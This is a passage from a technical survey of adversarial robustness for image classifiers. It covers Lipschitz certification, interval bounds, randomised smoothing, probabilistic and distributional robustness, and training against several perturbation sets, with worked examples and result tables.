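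Applying this rule with ε/2 makes the model globally robust at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive an answer, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each. The underlying classifier must give that point the same answer as each input, so the two inputs have the same answer.

Leino and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. This takes little compute, but the bound is often far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the bound was more than ten million. Their training method penalises every wrong answer and every abstention, which pushes the bound down, and the network they trained with it had a bound of 15.8. They also proved that if a model can certify a finite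 set of points using separate local bounds, some model can certify the same points using a global bound, although training may not find it.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Method | No attack | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Earlier certified training (BCP) | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
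| Network that can abstain | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | – | 64.2% |

The true robust accuracy of the network that can abstain is between 58.4% and 69.2%. For the ordinary network, we know only that its robust accuracy is between 0% and 31.9%. The 0% results from the enormous bound and doesn't mean the network fails on every input.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens as the radius grows. On MNIST, the method certified 95.7% of digits at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, while 97.8% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. At a radius of 1.58, the figures were 62.8% and 81.9%.

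Abstaining also changes what an attacker can do. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the strip as a margin that no change of size ε can cross. But a smaller change can still move an input into the strip, so an attacker who cannot replace one diagnosis with another may be able to stop the model from giving any. Whether this is acceptable depends on who handles the cases the model refuses.

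Lipschitz constants can also extend a guarantee from one part of a model to the whole. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a network that turns an image into a list of features, followed by a simple classifier that compares the features with typical examples of each class. If the classifier's answer is stable within a distance ε of the features, and the network stretches changes near the image by at most a factor L, then the whole model's answer is stable within ε/L of the image. For example, if ε were 0.6 and L were 3, the answer would be stable within 0.2 of the image.

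However, the theorem needs a proven value of L. Khan and colleagues encourage a small L by adding random noise to the training images and penalising any pair of inputs whose distance the network stretches too much. An untested pair may still violate the limit, so they call their robustness empirical, not certified. Under PGD at a radius of 0.20 on MNIST, their model kept about 52.9% accuracy, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models essentially collapsed.

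### Proof by interval bounds

Another way to prove a local guarantee is to follow the whole perturbation set through the network instead of individual changes. With interval bounds, a program stores only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. It computes these bounds for the inputs, then for each layer in turn through to the output.

Suppose an input has two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the output is z₁ + z₂.

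| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| z₂ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| z₁ + z₂, interval bound | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, true range | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The interval bound is sound because it contains the true range, but it is too wide. The lowest z₁ occurs only at x₂ = 0.3 and the lowest z₂ only at x₂ = 0.1, so no single input gives both. The program stores separate ranges for z₁ and z₂, so it loses the information that both depend on x₂.

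Suppose the classifier is correct when the output exceeds 0.7. No change in S can bring the output below 0.8, so the input is safe. But the interval method's lower bound is 0.6, so it cannot prove this. An attack would find no error and the proof would fail, and neither result alone would show whether the input is safe.

For a layer that computes Wx + b, the calculation is easiest with midpoints and half-widths. If the inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of its interval with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. A developer can train on the resulting worst-case loss, which is an upper bound on the inner maximum, whereas adversarial training with PGD minimises a lower bound.

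There are two common ways to tighten a bound. One is to track how each value depends on the inputs, which in the example would show that x₂ cancels. The other is to split S and bound each part separately. If we divide the range of x₂ into four parts of width 0.05, the lower bound for each part is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. All four bounds are above 0.7 and the parts together cover S, so the input is provably safe. In a real network with thousands of inputs and units, the number of parts can grow exponentially, and the computation may run out of time or memory.

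Verification tools combine both ideas, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost. Teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final test sets, so they could not tune a tool to particular problems. The competition uses standard file formats for networks and for the properties to prove. A tool can only prove the property that the user writes down, including the choice of S.

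### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation and treats the classifier as a black box. It relies on a connection between errors under random noise and the distance to the nearest error, which is exact for a linear classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. If x lies at an ℓ2 distance d from the decision boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hence

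$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this formula to argue that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error for a linear model is about 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. The neural networks in the study roughly followed the same relationship.

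In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned the formula into a guarantee for any classifier. They replaced F with a smoothed classifier G, which adds noise to x many times and returns the label that F gives most often. If F gives this label with probability p, then G provably keeps its answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

To see why, consider the region of inputs that F assigns to the top label. Moving x by δ moves the centre of the noise, and some of the noise leaves the region. Of all regions that contain a share p of the noise at x, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, which is the region of a linear classifier. After the move, this half-space still contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the noise, which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Every other region that starts with share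 p keeps at least as much, so the top label still has a majority.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, it takes 688 copies to conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The certificate covers every change in the ball, but it has a small chance of being wrong.

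The sampling makes certification slow. Leino and colleagues needed over ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set with randomised smoothing, compared with 0.4 seconds for their own method. The guarantee also applies to G, not F, so anyone who wants the protection has to keep evaluating noisy copies of each input when the model is in use.

The radius is small when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.16 has a radius of 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.0030, or about 0.76/255. This is less than one brightness step, so the ℓ∞ ball allows no change to an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ2 guarantee still covers some changes, such as changing one value across its whole range. But covering the usual ImageNet set, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With p = 0.99, that requires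 noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, which would leave little of the image intact.

### Worst cases over distributions

The guarantees so far give every input its own limit. Distributional robustness gives the adversary one budget for the whole data distribution D. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance W(Q, D), the smallest average distance over which one has to move inputs to turn D into another distribution Q. Training then becomes

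$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\;W(Q,D)\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, each 0.5 away from its nearest error. With a separate radius of 0.1 for each input, the adversary causes no errors. With a Wasserstein budget β of 0.1, the adversary can split a total movement of 100 × 0.1 = 10 among the inputs. This is enough to move 20 of them by 0.5 each, so accuracy falls to 80%. The robust optimization problem behind support vector machines pools its budget across examples in the same way.

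An adversary who moves every input by at most β also moves them by at most β on average, so the Wasserstein set includes everything that norm balls of radius β allow, and more. However, the guarantee limits the average loss, not the loss on a particular input, such as one patient's scan. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the average loss can rise by at most Kβ, but a few inputs may account for the entire increase.

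Searching over all distributions looks hopeless, but a price λ on distance splits the problem into one search per input:

$$\max_{Q:\;W(Q,D)\le\beta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\lambda\beta+\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\|\delta\|\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is λ for each unit of movement and averages at most λβ, so adding λβ back gives an upper bound for any λ of zero or more. In 2018, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi used this idea in a training method that resembles adversarial training but penalizes large changes instead of setting a hard limit. They penalized the squared size of the change, so if the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the inner search has a single peak that ordinary gradient steps can find.

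The user still has to choose the distance and the budget. A small budget under a pixel distance may not cover images from a new scanner, which can differ from the old images in every pixel.

### Random changes and the worst change

Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change causes an error, rather than whether any allowed change does. A worst-case change can have a much larger effect than a random one. In a linear classifier with 10,000 weights, all equal to 1, moving every input value by 0.01 in the same harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If each value instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the movements cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

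Suppose an input's score is 10 above the boundary. A random change would have to shift the score by ten standard deviations to cause an error. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean, the probability of this is at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². But an attacker can cause the error by moving each value by 0.001, a tenth of what S allows. The input is therefore almost perfectly robust in the probabilistic sense without being robust in the worst case.

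Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the probability of an error is often the more useful measure. Engineers judge safety-critical systems by how often they fail, such as the probability that an emergency shutdown fails when needed, and accept a risk below an agreed threshold. A worst-case analysis can show that an error exists somewhere in S, but not whether it would occur once a day or once in a billion years. Zhao also distinguishes this measure from randomised smoothing, which uses random noise to certify a radius. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, proposes training for robustness to most changes instead of all, to balance average and worst-case performance.

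If N random changes cause no error, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million samples. Multilevel splitting reduces the number of samples needed by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it could break a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten.

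### What training for random changes achieves

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods across 229 models. The table shows five of the methods for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The noise is drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. The noise columns count only images that the model classified correctly before noise was added, because keeping a wrong answer under noise is not a useful kind of robustness. The last column gives the accuracy on all test images under the most successful attack.

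| Training | No change | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| On the worst random draws (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial, for the widest error region | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

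Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the highest losses among the random draws. The last method searches for the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors, rather than the one with the highest loss, because removing a wide region lowers the failure probability more. It took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for training on noise.

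Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect, while training on random changes barely improves robustness to attacks. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness. The CVaR network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under another gradient attack with a different loss, so PGD had missed errors on about a third of the images.

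However, "for free" leaves out the accuracy lost on unaltered images. Multiplying the first column by a noise column gives the share of cases in which the model is right both before and after the noise. At a radius of 0.03, this share is 93.3% for training on noise and 83.5% for PGD training. At 0.12, it is 66.4% for training on noise and 79.5% for PGD training. Adversarial training is therefore about ten points worse for someone who expects only slight random noise, and it is better only when the noise is much larger.

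### The choice of a distribution

Uniform noise is a convenient assumption, and real disturbances may look quite different. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, for instance, test pathology images with blur and brightness changes instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the existing definitions expect the assessor to know the distribution of changes, which is rarely possible. They propose taking the lowest probability over a whole set P of distributions ω within S:

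$$\min_{\omega\in P}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(F(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The result is at most the probability under each distribution in P, and at least the worst-case robustness, which is 1 if every change in S is harmless and 0 otherwise. If P contains every distribution, the result equals worst-case robustness, because the adversary can pick the distribution that always returns the most harmful change. Probabilistic robustness therefore differs from the worst case only as far as someone can justify excluding such distributions, which makes the choice of P a second modelling choice on top of S.

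To estimate the measure, Wang and colleagues use Gaussian mixtures and train a small network to produce noise that causes as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet kept the right answer 99.30% of the time under uniform noise, 86.51% under the most harmful learned noise, and 6.33% under ten-step PGD.

They present these estimates as conservative, but the search for a harmful distribution can fail, just as an attack can. Their theorem implies that noise adapted to each image should do at least as much harm as noise chosen independently of the image. In the experiment, however, 95.01% of answers were correct under the adapted noise and 91.10% under the independent noise. The search had evidently missed more harmful distributions, so the estimates are upper bounds on the quantity they want to measure. The result also contradicts their conclusion that a stronger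 dependence on the input consistently gives lower values.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The newest proposal moves further from the worst case. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a bound on the failure probability. They state it in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but most of the terms cancel. For the usual cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, it implies

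$$\Pr_\delta\big(F(x+\delta)\ne y\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]}{\ln 2}$$

Whenever the model errs, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The probability of an error is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. For example, if the average loss under the noise is 0.05, the model fails with probability at most 7.2%.

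Their algorithm draws changes that tend to have a high loss and gives each one a weight proportional to e^(−cL), where L is the change's loss and c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two changes with losses of 1 and 3 receive weights of 88% and 12%. The original form of adversarial training would put all the weight on the change with the higher loss. In their experiments, the method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and adding the weights to PGD training also helped.

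With enough samples, these weights exactly cancel the preference for high losses, leaving the average loss under random noise. In theory, the method therefore has the same objective as training on noisy images, which in *PRBench* produced a network with no robustness to attacks. With the few samples that are practical during training, the method probably stays closer to adversarial training.

The main objection to such methods is that an attacker does not draw changes at random. In the linear example, an attacker with access to the weights finds the harmful direction immediately, however rare it is among random changes. Reducing the weight of the worst changes gives up protection against the ones an attacker would look for. Zhao accepts that worst-case robustness is the relevant measure in malicious settings, and argues for using probabilities mainly in benign ones.

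An attacker who can only try random changes still benefits from repeated attempts. If a model fails on 1% of random changes to an image, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99%, but someone who submits 100 independently altered copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The 1% figure describes the risk only if no one can see the model's answers and keep a change that worked.

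## Several sets at once, and sets that no norm describes

Each of these guarantees covers a single perturbation set, but an attacker or an accident can change an input in ways that fall outside it. An image may have faint noise everywhere, a few bright dots, or a slight rotation. A developer who has made a model robust to one of these changes will want to know how that affects its robustness to the others.

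As with two norm balls, robustness to one set guarantees robustness to another only when the first set contains the second. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on weight statistics to adversarial training, tests CIFAR-10 networks against three norm balls at once. In one test, the radii are 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 size of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball and the test effectively covers two sets. In another test, the radii are 8/255, 1.5 and 12, and no ball contains another.

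### How far robustness carries over

When neither set contains the other, a developer has to measure how well training against one protects against the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks, each against one kind of change, and then attacked them with other kinds. Their ℓ∞ ball had a radius of 4/255, and their ℓ1 ball had a radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A third set allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 test images.

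| Training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| On ℓ∞ changes | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| On ℓ1 changes | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| On rotations and shifts | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |

Training on ℓ1 changes gave substantial protection against ℓ∞ changes, while training on ℓ∞ changes gave much less against ℓ1. Training on rotations gave none against ℓ∞ noise. But ℓ1 training does not always protect against ℓ∞ changes. On MNIST, the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ1 changes had 0.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ1 changes of up to 12, and it had 0.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 0.03. Even within the ℓ1 ball it was trained on, its accuracy fell to 7.9% when the evaluation added gradient-free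 attacks.

The search used in training may explain part of this difference. Tramèr and Boneh found that training with their ℓ1 attack produced no general robustness when the attack changed a fixed share of the values at each step, so they drew that share at random for each attack. Two developers can therefore specify the same kind of set and get networks that differ greatly in their robustness to changes both inside and outside it.

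*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies what else affects the transfer. It takes 40 pretrained image networks and trains them further on six small image datasets, always against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The tests also include ℓ2 changes of up to 2, ℓ1 changes of up to 75, and 11 common corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. With two loss functions and three ways of continuing the training, this gives 7,200 measurements.

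Every training run used the same perturbation set, yet performance varied widely. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, although newer attention-based designs attract more interest. The TRADES loss did better overall than plain adversarial training. When little computation was available for fine-tuning, networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet clearly did best. How far robustness extends beyond S therefore depends partly on choices other than S. However, the corruptions were synthetic, and by the study's own account a gap remains between them and the changes that real systems meet.

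### A task in which one kind of robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that training on more kinds of change cannot always fix incomplete transfer. They use the task of Tsipras and colleagues. With the same numbers as before, the first feature matches the label y 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of ηy, where η = 0.03. The ℓ∞ attacker again has a radius of 2η, and the proof adds an ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2.

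Against the ℓ∞ attacker, a classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy, while one that uses the sum of the weak features falls below 1%. The order reverses against the ℓ1 attacker, which can use its whole budget on the first feature to turn +1 into −1. This reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 5%. The sum of the weak features has mean 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so changing it by 2 barely matters, and the second classifier's accuracy stays above 99%.

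For both classifiers, the two accuracies add up to about 100%, and Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can do better. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature of a positive example down by 2η. The first feature still looks positive, but the weak features now look exactly like those of a negative example. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same combination by reversing the sign of a negative example's first feature. These two altered examples have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gains accuracy on one loses the same amount on the other.

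In symbols, let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this mixture, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture, with a first feature that looks negative and weak features that look positive. Since both labels are equally common,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\ell_\infty}=\tfrac12\big(a+1-b\big),\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\ell_1}=\tfrac12\big(b+1-a\big)$$

The sum is 1 for every classifier, and stronger attacks within the same balls can only lower it. An attacker who may choose either set for each input can therefore keep any classifier's accuracy at or below 50%, the accuracy of a classifier that always answers +1.

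A related theorem covers ℓ∞ noise and small shifts. The features form a grid, like pixels, and a shift can move the informative feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that ignores those positions withstands the shifts but has to rely on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The average error over the two sets is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

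Tramèr and Boneh point out that such tasks are much simpler than real data, so the conflict may not be inevitable in practice. The proof depends on altered examples of opposite classes looking exactly alike. If the altered versions of different classes never coincide, some classifier can withstand both sets, as in the separation rule. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with photographs, networks trained on two sets at once reached 100% accuracy on their altered training images and failed only on new ones, so the difficulty may come from limited data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that robust accuracy falls when the attacker may use ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, but that the error still shrinks as the number of examples grows.

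### Training on several sets

Suppose a developer wants robustness to sets S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh tried two natural extensions of adversarial training. The average scheme runs one attack per set and trains on all the results:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The maximum scheme also runs every attack but trains only on the change with the highest loss:

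$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The maximum scheme is the original min-max problem with the union of the sets as S, so it matches an attacker who picks the most harmful kind of change for each input. The average scheme can leave a high loss on one set when doing so lowers the losses on the others. Both schemes need one search per set for each batch, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of sets.

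The table compares the jointly trained networks with specialists, each trained on one set. In the joint columns, an image counts as correct only if every attack from every set fails.

| Data and sets | Specialists, each on its own set | Average scheme, all sets | Maximum scheme, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞ 0.3, ℓ1 10, ℓ2 2 | 91.1%, 78.5%, 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞ 0.3, rotations and shifts | 91.4%, 94.6% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
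| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ 4/255, ℓ1 7.8 | 71.0%, 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ 4/255, rotations and shifts | 71.0%, 82.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

If a joint network matched every specialist on that specialist's own set, its accuracy against all the attacks together could at best equal the lowest specialist accuracy, and only if its errors under the different attacks fell on the same images. The maximum scheme falls short of that limit by 5 to 8 points in three of the four cases and by 19 points in the first, where gradient masking made the training attacks weaker than they looked. Little of the shortfall comes from errors falling on different images, since the joint networks also did worse than the specialists on each set separately. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the maximum scheme on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had 65.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes alone, while the ℓ∞ specialist had 71.0%.

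Still, the networks trained on several sets at once did far better against the combined attacks than any network trained on only one. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ changes classified 8.7% of images correctly when the attacker could also rotate or shift them.

Maini and colleagues argue that both schemes waste information because each search is limited to its own set. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), uses a single search for all the norms. At each iteration, it tries one step for each norm from the current change, projects each result onto the corresponding ball and continues from the one with the highest loss. The same search can therefore take a step suited to ℓ∞ and then one suited to ℓ1. Maini and colleagues compared the schemes on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

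| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Maximum scheme | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average scheme | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD comes within four points of the accuracy on ℓ∞ changes of a model trained only on them, while also resisting the other two sets. On ℓ2 changes it beats the model trained only on those, so training on several sets does not always reduce robustness to each of them. The average scheme beats the maximum scheme here, although only the maximum scheme has the right objective in theory. On MNIST the maximum scheme does better, at 42.1% against 34.9% for the average scheme, and MSD reaches 58.4%.

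MSD leads partly because it is easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% accuracy against all three sets, while only 10% of the runs with the maximum scheme exceeded 40%. Maini and colleagues had to increase the ℓ1 radius in training from 10 to 12 to get reasonable results from the average scheme, so the network trained on a larger set than the one it was meant to withstand. Tramèr and Boneh's own network had reached 52.4% with the maximum scheme at the same radii. The evaluations used different attacks, but the comparison suggests that MSD's advantage on MNIST is smaller than the 16 points Maini and colleagues measured.

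After joint training with MSD, a network's remaining weaknesses seem to depend more on large changes to single values than those of a network trained only on ℓ1 changes. Shirian and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with ℓ1 changes and capped how far any single value could move. For the MSD network, they had to allow 64/255 per value to preserve at least 95% of the attack's successes. For the network trained only on ℓ1 changes, 32/255 was enough under the stronger of their two attacks.

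An alternating scheme can also switch sets between batches, which avoids the extra searches. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed such a method in 2022, using either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ ball for each batch and leaving out ℓ2. The reason is geometric, and a linear classifier shows it most simply. An ℓ1 attacker can lower the score by ε₁ times the largest weight, and an ℓ∞ attacker by ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights. Since the sum of the squared weights is at most the product of these two quantities,

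$$\max\big(\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\;\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\;\|w\|_2$$

A linear classifier that withstands both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls therefore also withstands every ℓ2 change up to √(ε₁ε∞). For the radii of Maini and colleagues, this is √(12 × 0.03) = 0.6, which covers their ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For the larger radii in *S2O*, it is about 0.61, far below the ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so the ℓ2 ball adds a requirement there. Neural networks are only roughly linear near an input, so the formula only suggests which sets need separate training. Croce and Hein reported that three passes through CIFAR-10 were enough to make a network that was robust in one norm robust in several.

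### Combining changes from different sets

When the allowed changes are a union of several sets, an attacker can rotate an image or add noise to it, but can't do a little of both. To test such mixtures, Tramèr and Boneh scale a change from one set by β and a change from another by 1 − β, with β between 0 and 1, and then apply both.

Mixing changes from two norm balls doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. If the worst changes in the two balls lower the score by A and B, a mixture that scales the first by β and the second by 1 − β lowers it by βA + (1 − β)B, which is at most the larger of A and B. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because a rotation moves pixel values around and its effect on the score isn't proportional to the angle.

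The experimental results roughly match this theory. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with the maximum scheme on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, mixing the two kinds of change lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For the one trained on ℓ∞ changes and rotations, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and for the corresponding MNIST network it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. These mixtures split one budget between the two kinds of change, whereas a tilted camera in poor light may cause both at full strength.

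### Norm balls and human judgement

Possibly no norm is suitable for defining the perturbation set. Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter argued in 2018 that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar to people. It isn't necessary because, for example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, but most people would not notice it. To show that closeness isn't sufficient, they ran tests in which people could see a different class in images that were close to the originals in norm.

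The usual defence of norm balls is that they provide a necessary first test. Let T be the set of all changes that preserve the correct label. If a ball is small enough to lie inside T, a model that fails on the ball cannot be robust to T, and finding the failure requires no model of human vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, gives a similar justification, that the norms model perception imperfectly but make the threat model mathematically explicit.

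This defence supports conclusions only from a failed test. A model that passes may still fail on changes in T outside the ball, and if the ball extends beyond T, the test can reject a model for giving the right answer. The defence also does not justify training on the ball alone. On MNIST, the network trained on ℓ∞ changes had 91.4% accuracy within its ball but 0.2% against rotations and shifts, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network.

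### Rotations and shifts

Logan Engstrom and colleagues studied rotations and shifts in 2017. Their set for an image x contains every image that results from rotating x by an angle φ and shifting it by u pixels horizontally and v pixels vertically:

$$S(x)=\{\,T_{u,v,\varphi}(x)\;:\;|u|\le 3,\;|v|\le 3,\;|\varphi|\le 30^\circ\,\}$$

Another image belongs to this set if some values of u, v and φ reproduce it. Trying many combinations is practical because there are only three parameters, compared with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Seven whole-pixel shifts along each axis and 31 angles spaced two degrees apart give 7 × 7 × 31 = 1,519 versions of each image.

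Such a search is more reliable than following the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods often missed harmful rotations, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and position vary. For training, a much smaller search was enough, one that draws ten combinations at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. Training this way, Tramèr and Boneh raised accuracy under the full search from 5.9% to 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.0% to 94.6% on MNIST.

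Testing every combination of angle and shift on a grid proves robustness at the grid points, but not between them. A full proof has to bound how much each pixel can change over a small range of angles and shifts, and then compute how those bounds carry through the network. Mislav Balunović and colleagues developed a method for this in 2019. Dividing the set into small parts and proving robustness on each is feasible because the set has so few dimensions.

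The details of the transformation can also reveal the attack. Rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph leaves black corners where the original has no pixels. A network could learn to detect these corners and process those images in a way that suits rotated ones. It would do well in the test but might fail on real photographs from a tilted camera, which have no black corners. The set therefore differs from the changes it is supposed to represent, even though its formula describes rotation exactly.

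### Distances that imitate perception

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi took a different approach in 2020 and replaced the norm of the pixel changes with an estimate of how different two images look. They used a distance called LPIPS, which compares the internal features φ that a neural network computes for each image:

$$S(x)=\{\,x' : \|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

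Membership is easy to test by running both images through the network and comparing their features. The search is harder than for a norm ball. No simple formula projects an image back into the set, because projection requires finding an image with prescribed features. One of their attacks therefore adds to the loss a penalty for exceeding the radius and follows the gradient of the combined expression.

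Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on this set and tested them on five other attacks, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, small spatial distortions and changes of colour. Their network was more than twice as accurate as the next best against all five together, although it had trained on none of them. This is good evidence that a set closer to human perception improves transfer to unseen changes.

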